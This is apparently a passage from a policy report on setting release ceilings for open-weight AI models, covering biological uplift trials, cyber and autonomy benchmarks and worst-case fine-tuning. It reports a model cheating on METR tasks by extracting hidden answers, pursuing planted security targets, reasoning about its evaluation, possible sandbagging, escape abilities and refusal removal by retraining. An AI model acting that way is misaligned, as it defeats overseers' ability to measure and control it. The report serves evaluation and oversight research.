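Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the open version, apparently based on 1.2. Meta said that the model had received extra safety training and had met the release thresholds in its framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It published detailed results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report "soon", but anyone could already download the model and run it on two powerful desktop computers. Safety training should count for little in the decision to release weights, because users can undo it. No federal scheme would have required Meta to wait for the full report, since, according to The Straits Times, the White House exempted open-weight models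 from even its voluntary tests.

The Manhattan Institute's proposal rewards developers for accepting evaluation, but the reward is least useful to a developer that already publishes freely and doesn't want to coordinate with its rivals. The proposal would mainly bind the large closed labs, which are reluctant to publish even their older models, while the startup most likely to upload a dangerous model could ignore it.

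Congress could close that gap by requiring every developer whose model exceeded a threshold to keep the weights private until an outside evaluator had approved them. The developer could still offer hosted access at any time. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could also hold a model at the hosted stage, but the government would have to show the danger, whereas a staged law would require the developer to show that publication was safe enough.

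## Where a biological threshold would lie and how it is measured

Whether Congress chose a licence, a stop order or staged release, somebody would have to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set two thresholds for their own models. Testers can check whether a model has crossed one by giving it an exam, observing what novices achieve with it, or retraining it to be as dangerous as possible and then testing it again.

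### The companies' lines

OpenAI's lower threshold is "High". In biology, a High model gives novices enough help, beyond what they could do without it, to create a known biological threat, according to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The upper threshold, "Critical", is for models that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

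Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns new weapons. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing models' refusals, reports where recent models from both companies stand.

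| Line | What a model must be able to do | Where the developer places its models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help novices create a known biological threat | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.5 above; gpt-oss-120b below |
| OpenAI, Critical | Open a new route to severe harm | GPT-5.5 below |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic training make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could be catastrophic | Mythos Preview probably above; Opus 4.8 plausibly gives this kind of help |
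| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon | Opus 4.8 below |

A ceiling at High or CB-1 would keep the weights of a model like GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview private, while one at Critical or CB-2 would allow a company to publish those of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. The choice of level therefore matters far more than which company's wording is used.

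The companies wrote these thresholds mainly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and that a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI cannot monitor the users of published weights or block their requests, so for an open model the same threshold comes much closer to a ban on release.

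The definitions are also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, points out that the definition of High does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. At 0.01 per cent, one in every 10,000 people who tried to make a weapon would succeed, and one could be enough if the pathogen were contagious. No trial could find an effect that small, because it would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one success.

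A company can also change its thresholds whenever it likes. CB-2 used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The current wording, which Anthropic (2026) adopted on 26 May, requires a model that could replace top specialists from start to finish. This seems to raise the threshold, though Anthropic calls it a clarification. A model that greatly sped up an expert team without replacing anyone might have met the old description but not the new one.

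None of the federal proposals described so far appears to name a biological level. The FRONTIER Act's criterion is whether a model could contribute to harm on a certain scale, and Warner's bill leaves the tests to a new board. NTIA's grid came closest because it included how much education a weapon-maker would need, but it was only an illustration. SecureBio, a nonprofit that writes many of the tests in this field, doubts in its essay *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that a single clear line exists. It expects danger to emerge gradually, since a user still has to obtain materials and do the physical work, and notes that policymakers have yet to decide who could declare a threshold crossed.

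### Exams for models

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions cover practical problems in a virology laboratory but leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model scores only if it picks all the true ones and no false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16. The human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models or colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in the test's original study outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists.

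Open models now outscore experts too. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model, and compared it with 12 other open models. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results from four of SecureBio's tests, shown below as the percentage of correct answers. The expert column gives SecureBio's reference figures, some of which are not exact averages.

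| Test | Human experts | Beam | Kimi K3 | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (107 text questions) | 21.1 | 52 | 50.5 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Human pathogens (100) | 31 | 61 | 60 | 61 (Beam) |
| Molecular biology (200) | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology (96) | 14 | 37.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |

All 13 models beat the expert figure on the human-pathogen test, and the lowest scored 48.3 per cent. A ceiling set at the expert figure would therefore cover all of them, and people have already downloaded these models. Congress could set a higher ceiling, such as 80 per cent, but nobody knows whether a model that scores 80 is more dangerous in practice than one that scores 60.

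These results also show that a compute threshold would work poorly in biology. Beam, the model with the highest pathogen score, uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion weights for any one token and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in several federal proposals. Later training would add to this figure.

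Which model ranks as most capable depends on the exam. Beam came first on human pathogens but eleventh out of 13 on both tasks that Reflection AI took from ABC-Bench, in which a model has to carry out a task with software. One task is to design DNA pieces that a supplier could make, and the other is to get a hazardous sequence past suppliers' checks. A law that relied on one test could easily allow the release of a model that would be blocked under another.

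Refusals can also lower a model's score. SecureBio combines several tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, which has risen clearly from one generation of models to the next. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family, but only because their developers trained them to refuse risky questions. A tester who counted refusals as wrong answers would underestimate what an open model can do, because its users can remove the refusals.

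### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps the people using it, which is closer to what High and CB-1 describe than the knowledge an exam tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

The study recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance, in four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff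 who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI models (5.2 per cent of that group) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed them, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.759).

People who used the models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people in the AI group than in the internet group completed the step.

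Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that a model makes success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but the models could also have reduced success by about a quarter or increased it by a factor of about two and a half. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

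The trial is therefore weak evidence that models give no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The success rates are weak evidence of how many novices could make a weapon. The participants' work was easier than an attacker's would be, because they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately. But an attacker could spend longer than eight weeks.

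### How many people a trial would need

Suppose a law lets a developer publish a model unless a trial shows that it doubles novices' success. Take the 6.6 per cent of the internet group as the starting rate, so that a doubling gives 13.2 per cent. The usual standards are a 5 per cent risk of mistaking chance for a real difference, which puts 1.96 into the formula, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling, which adds 0.84. The number of people in each group is then:

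(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)²

= 7.84 × 0.1762 ÷ 0.00436

≈ 317

That is roughly 320 people in each group, or 640 in all, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. A test that looked only for an increase, as theirs did, would need about 250 in each group. Detecting a smaller increase, of 1.42 times from the same starting rate, would require about 1,500 people in each group.

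A laboratory the size of the one in the trial would need five eight-week rounds, or about nine months, to test 640 people. Several laboratories could work at the same time, but even a single eight-week round is longer than the typical gap between a leading AI developer's frontier models. Two new models came out during the trial, and the paper appeared six months after the last session.

A law that let developers publish weights until a trial proved uplift would almost never stop a model in time. A trial the size of the one Hong and colleagues ran would fail to detect the effect of a model that doubled the odds of success about two times in three. Requiring developers to keep weights private until a large trial had finished would delay every capable open model by months, including the harmless ones.

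Vaccines and protective equipment have long lead times, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) stress in *The Next Mythos Moments*, so a government that waited for a clear trial result would also lose time it needs to prepare them.

Export law can also slow testing. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025) that many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign nationals. Sharing some test results with them counts as an export, even inside the United States, and getting permission can take a month or more. A company in a hurry may leave those experts out or test less. OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation in October 2025, while Bloomfield and colleagues want a narrow exemption for genuine safety tests.

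A more practical rule would use large trials to measure how much uplift the strongest closed models give novices, and quick tests to compare each new open model with those closed models. If a trial found little uplift from a closed model, and an open model did worse than it on every quick test, the developer could release the open model without running its own trial. This approach depends on the quick tests tracking real danger reasonably well.

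### Trials on paper and on a computer

Most other trials have asked people to write a plan or answer questions rather than do laboratory work. In an early one, RAND divided participants into 15 teams, gave some only internet access and others AI models from 2023 as well, and found no significant difference between the two groups' attack plans.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn "material uplift" into something a tester can check. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, defined in advance who counts as a novice, which stages of an attack a plan must cover, and the minimum harm it must aim for (100 casualties). One group planned with a model from the start, another used only public tools, and a third planned without the model and then revised its plan with the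 model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

By one measure, the model gave expert-quality instructions in all four fields the researchers tested: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. But they confirmed material uplift only in the radiological field. A biological ceiling based on the quality of a model's answers could therefore block a release that a ceiling based on uplift would allow.

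Reflection AI's trial of Beam was much smaller. Ten people without a science background used a pre-launch version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3. Each had five hours to plan, on paper, how to recreate a historical pandemic virus. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi user earned about 85 per cent of that group's points. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero.

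Reflection AI acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant, but concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The many zero scores suggest the same, but nobody in the trial worked without a model, so it cannot show what either one added. Ten people are also too few to rule much out. If one in ten scores above zero, the true share could still be as high as about 45 per cent.

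Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" under its own marginal-risk framework, meaning that Beam does not materially worsen the threat compared with similar open models. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but no laboratory trial of any 2026 model seems to have been published yet.

A law would also have to define "novice", because these studies define it differently. Half of the participants in the Boston laboratory came from biological fields. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a relevant subject but no completed degree, while Reflection AI chose people with no science background at all. A model might help the Boston participants a great deal but barely help Reflection AI's.

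### Worst-case fine-tuning

Reflection AI's biology section describes tests of Beam as users would receive it. It does not mention retraining the model to be more dangerous, which an attacker could do. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that the government needs tests for open models that assume the built-in safeguards will fail, and that it should develop these tests before a crisis.

OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues at the company assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. They also trained it on biology questions and taught it to search the web more effectively.

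The researchers then compared the retrained model with a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had placed o3, one of its closed models, below High. They also compared the retrained model with three open models from China, which they did not retrain: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. The retrained model was generally the strongest of the open models, although on most tests another open model came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would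 not significantly advance the frontier.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and decided that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High threshold even after retraining. OpenAI then published the weights. Thinking Machines ran similar tests before releasing Inkling, so the method is not limited to the largest companies.

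Comparing a retrained gpt-oss with rival models as released is slightly unfair to gpt-oss. Retraining the Chinese models would probably have raised their scores, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, and made gpt-oss's added risk look smaller. This hardly matters for a fixed ceiling, which depends on whether gpt-oss itself crosses the line. But a marginal-risk test depends heavily on how the models compare, so a regulator running one should retrain the rivals too.

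Worst-case fine-tuning is the most useful available method for open weights, because it tests the kind of model an attacker could make and takes much less time than a large trial. The fine-tuning has to be done well, and a developer that wants to release a model has little reason to try hard, so someone else should do it or at least check it. Even a skilful tester measures the result mostly with exams, so the method is only as reliable as those exams.

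### Do test scores predict danger?

Zhang and colleagues think the scores point to a real change in what novices can do. They gave 57 people with little experience in biology difficult questions and computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who could not (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

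Hong and colleagues tested models of the same generation in a laboratory and found no such jump. They suggest that experts write exam questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Physical skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the people with models lost confidence in them between weeks two and eight. Forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but 5.2 per cent did.

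Assessors currently can't prove that a higher index makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory "rather than just better at passing structured AI tests", an objection raised by a reader of SecureBio's essay.

Supporters of the tests still have a strong reply, because in the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than novices who used them. The novices were therefore not getting all the help the models could give. Users will get better at asking, and newer models may need less skilful questions. In the laboratory trial, models frequently got the details of one genetic-design task wrong, but Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems make far fewer errors of that kind. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

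The two findings are compatible. The novices in one study had to find correct answers, which is what language models are best at, while those in the other also had to carry out the procedures by hand. A low exam score is therefore stronger evidence that a model poses little biological risk than a high score is that it poses a serious one. A model that cannot answer basic questions about pathogens is unlikely to help anyone make one, but someone using a high-scoring model must still do the physical work. The leading open models no longer score low, so exams can now clear only the weaker ones.

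That supports a ceiling with some safety margin below the level at which danger would be certain, but not a ban on every model that beats experts in an exam. For models in between, a regulator could ask for worst-case fine-tuning and a comparison with models that researchers have already studied in a trial. Standard tests would help. A review cited by Gupta and colleagues found that no developer's report met a common set of criteria for describing chemical and biological tests.

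### Models trained on biological sequences

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can predict what a sequence does or propose a new one, but they cannot answer an exam question or guide a beginner through a procedure. Biden's 2023 order set a separate reporting threshold for them of 10^23 operations, and no similar federal figure has replaced it.

The companies' thresholds fit sequence models badly. High and CB-1 concern novices, who would struggle to use a sequence model at all. CB-2 concerns new weapons, the more relevant danger, but it describes a model that can replace specialists throughout the process. A sequence model that solved only the hardest design problem for a skilled team would not meet that description. A ceiling would need a separate threshold for such tools, perhaps based on whether they can design dangerous features that existing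 tools cannot.

Developers can leave data on dangerous viruses out of training, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that fine-tuning can partly restore the missing abilities. A realistic test would therefore involve fine-tuning the model on the omitted data and measuring what it can then do. The review also describes an experimental way of locking an open genomic model's weights that makes common forms of retraining less effective at recovering virus-related abilities.

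*ABC-Bench* (2026), the source of the two software tasks that Beam attempted, suggests restricting particular skills and taking the most care with open-weight models. Developers would try to suppress a model's ability to evade DNA screening for all users, while approved researchers could still get help designing DNA fragments. The developer of a sequence model might publish a version without the most sensitive abilities and host the full version for vetted laboratories.

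A language model can operate a biological sequence model for a user. A novice would describe a goal in ordinary English, and the language model would run the specialist software and interpret the output. Each model might be below its own threshold when tested alone, so a regulator would also need to test the language model with the best open biological tools connected to it.

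## Where cyber and autonomy thresholds would lie and how they are measured

Hacking skill is easier to measure than help with biology, because testers can let a model break into a computer network they built for the purpose but cannot ask it to make a real pathogen. Autonomy is harder to measure than either, partly because people use the word for at least three different things.

### OpenAI's two cyber levels

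OpenAI uses the labels High and Critical for hacking as well as biology. A High model makes larger-scale attacks possible, either by running a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model can, without human help, find flaws in many well-protected critical systems that their makers don't know about ("zero-days") and write working attacks that exploit them. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

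OpenAI's High and Critical levels overlap. In another post, OpenAI described High models as ones that might write working zero-day attacks on "well-defended systems", which sounds much like Critical. The levels still differ in how many systems the model can defeat and how much human help it needs.

Both levels also cover larger disasters than the bills in Congress do. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, so a model could fall short of High and still be dangerous enough for a stop order.

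In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in hacking for the first time. It later put GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and described the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the test material had leaked into Astra's training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also took over a computer through a hardened browser.

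OpenAI based its conclusion on all of this together rather than on a single score. That is sensible for a company judging its own model, but a developer challenging such a conclusion in court would have no deciding score to dispute.

A ceiling at High would have kept the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol private, while a ceiling at Critical would have allowed OpenAI to publish them and blocked only Astra's. OpenAI still prepared to release Astra, with its most advanced hacking functions limited at first to a small group of testers. It could not have restricted access this way if it had published the weights.

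Congress should not simply copy these levels into law, because the company can change them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework. The federal benchmark under the June order would also be hard to copy, because it is classified.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has publicly described its main test, "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from initial exploration to complete takeover. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Testers give the model up to 100 million tokens per attempt and count the steps it completes.

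AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated network takeover. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the simulation in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts.

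A law that prohibited publishing any model that finishes The Last Ones in at least half its attempts would allow the first version of Mythos Preview but not the second. If the law instead prohibited models that complete at least half the steps on average, it would cover both, because the first version completed 69 per cent. Full completions are the better measure for an unsupervised attack. Average progress matters more if a criminal with some skill can help the model past the step where it gets stuck.

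Ten attempts are also too few for a legal decision. A model that succeeds three times out of ten could have a true success rate from 7 to 65 per cent, and one that succeeds six times could have a rate from 26 to 88 per cent. Testers would need about 200 attempts to show reliably that a model with a true rate of 60 per cent is above a 50 per cent threshold. Those attempts would take a lot of computing, but they can run at the same time.

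The simulation is easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. That may justify concern, since many small clinics have such networks. But the result cannot show that a model is Critical, because OpenAI's definition concerns hardened targets. AISI is developing simulations with active defences.

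Tests can also become too easy within months. AISI has a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, and only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Any law that named a particular test would need to let an agency replace that test quickly.

### Why a cyber ceiling costs defenders more

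A model that can find and exploit security flaws for a criminal can also do so for the company defending against them. Companies already pay security experts to break into their networks and report how they did it. A programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and may write a working attack to prove that it matters. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used a private version of Mythos to find and patch weaknesses, as did Mozilla. They think such defenders may have needed only a few weeks' head start.

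Far fewer people have a legitimate need for help recreating a dangerous virus than for help with cybersecurity. A biological ceiling would inconvenience some researchers but barely affect hospitals or software companies. A cyber ceiling would take a useful tool from anyone who runs their own software, and would probably also block the release of some of the best programming models.

Many defenders could use hosted models instead, but OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including cyberdefence. Another company's guardrails blocked Hugging Face in a similar way in July.

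But attackers need only one unpatched flaw, so publishing a strong model as soon as it is ready would favour them at first. Their advantage should shrink as defenders use the model to repair old software, although new software will contain new flaws.

A cyber ceiling could be fairly high and could rise as defenders catch up. A biological ceiling should probably be lower and change more slowly, because instructions for making a pathogen, unlike many cyberattacks, can't be made useless by a software update.

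### Three meanings of autonomy

Proposals to limit "autonomous" models usually mean one or more of the following:

- the model can do long tasks without supervision;
- the model can do the work of AI researchers, including work on its own successors;
- the model can escape its developer's control and keep itself running.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, one model might spend a week rewriting a company's accounting software without being able to improve an AI model, while another might speed up AI research a great deal but stay on servers its developer controls. OpenAI used to group all three abilities under "Model Autonomy" but separated them in April 2025. Of the three, it set High and Critical thresholds only for AI research, because it thought the threats from the other two were not yet well enough understood.

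| Meaning | Company policies | Bills in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Long unsupervised work | OpenAI studies it without setting a threshold | FRONTIER Act, for attacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as part of its definition of superintelligence |
| Automated AI research | OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds; Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" | Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which would require disclosure and audits |
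| Escape from control | OpenAI studies it without setting a threshold; Meta's policy covers loss of control | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's draft; the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill |

Each of the three can be dangerous without the others, so a ceiling on "autonomy" in general would give testers little idea what to test.

### Measuring long tasks

The best-known measure of long unsupervised work comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first establishes how long skilled people take on each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed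 half the time. Task length means the time a person takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the choice of 50 per cent reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability but only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the 50 per cent figure does not measure reliable performance. This is a good objection when deciding whether to trust a model with a company's accounts, but it matters less for a ceiling because an attacker may be satisfied with a model that fails half the time.

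Trying again does not always help an attacker. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose a law prohibits publishing any model with a 50 per cent time horizon above 24 hours, and OpenAI wants to publish GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested that model in June and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

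| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval | Under a 24-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | May publish |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | May not publish |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | May not publish |

Whether OpenAI may publish the model depends only on the scoring rule. Congress could choose a rule in advance, but the developer would still have good grounds for an appeal because both of METR's intervals include 24 hours.

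METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is a poor rule for a safety ceiling, because cheating can take hacking skill and counting it as failure makes the model look less capable. A developer might even benefit from a model that cheats on the hardest tasks, since the lower score could keep it under the ceiling. The rule makes sense for measuring useful work, because a customer does not want a program that only appears to pass its tests. A regulator should report cheating separately and examine what skill it took.

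METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a 24-hour ceiling would be beyond what the test can reliably measure. METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if some tasks are too hard for the model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. When Metavert checked on 6 October, METR's log of horizon measurements had no entry after 8 May.

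A model's measured time horizon also depends on the tasks used to test it. When METR introduced its current set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, according to METR (2026). A law that set a threshold in hours would also have to specify the tasks.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks used to measure time horizons are too tidy. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google suggesting that models manage much shorter tasks in real research, where goals are unclear and answers can't be checked automatically. If he is right, time horizons overstate what models can do at work, and they would also overstate the danger of real attacks, which are untidy too.

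### Measuring AI research and escape

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI research if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher at the company a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if with its help the company makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

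In November METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks at Anthropic was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A doubling is far below the fivefold speed in OpenAI's definition of Critical. The two companies use different baselines, but the comparison still shows that the effect of a legal ceiling would depend heavily on whose threshold the law adopts.

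METR needed interviews and confidential data from Anthropic to make this estimate, and the public report leaves out most of the evidence METR found most useful because Anthropic removed it. The estimate also describes a whole company, with its staff and computing power. Someone who downloaded one of its models would not work at the same pace, so a release ceiling needs a measure of the model itself.

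METR's newer "expenditure horizon" is the most that can be spent on a model before human labour becomes a cheaper way to achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, with gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively. An outside tester could run the same trial on an open model, but one contest is a narrow basis for a law.

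Whether a model escapes depends on its ability to do so and its tendency to try. OpenAI describes the ability as surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring the resources to keep running. Hacking tests measure part of this ability, since a model may first have to break out of a secure environment. To study the tendency, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra, which is better at hacking, never did.

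Such a result is much less reassuring for open weights than for a hosted model, because a user could retrain the open model or simply tell it to escape. A ceiling on open models should therefore depend mainly on ability.

A model's abilities are hard to measure if it behaves differently when tested. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and proposes to assume the highest plausible score when it suspects sandbagging. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation it was in, which makes the concern less theoretical.

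### What users can add after release

A test at release measures what a model can do with the tools and computing power the testers gave it. People who download the weights can connect the model to new hacking software, write a better program to manage its work, run many copies at once or let it work for longer. They can also train it further, and worst-case fine-tuning covers only some of what they might achieve. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

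*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how models' test results change when they can use more computing. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The gains depended heavily on the subject. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems, but larger-than-usual budgets added about one point or less on two software-engineering tests.

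Nobody can recall published weights if tests turn out to have underestimated the model's capabilities, so the ceiling for open models should be set somewhat below the score considered dangerous.

Suppose officials consider a model dangerous once it can take over a simulated network in 50 per cent of attempts. A new open model succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts with 10 million tokens and 42 per cent with 100 million. Both results are below the threshold, but the tenfold increase in tokens added 12 points. If the trend continues, an attacker who uses a billion tokens will succeed in 54 per cent of attempts.

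Officials could allow 12 points for that extra computing. Suppose they also find that better tools raised earlier open models' scores by about 8 points in the year after release. The total margin would then be 20 points, so they would refuse publication of any model that scored 30 per cent or above in a test with 100 million tokens. This model scored 42 and would stay private, but one that scored 25 could be published.

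These numbers are hypothetical, but testers could estimate real ones by retesting older open models with the newest tools. They should publish results for several budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. Results from low to high budgets would show what different attackers could do, from an ordinary criminal to a well-funded group.

A margin would keep some models private that would never have become dangerous. It could still be too small if someone discovered a much better way to run old models, or if further training produced a large jump, as it did between the two versions of Mythos Preview. Officials would have to decide how far ahead to look. A year might be reasonable for hacking, because defenders can fix many flaws in that time, but the margin would have to last much longer in biology.

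### Which measures are ready for a law

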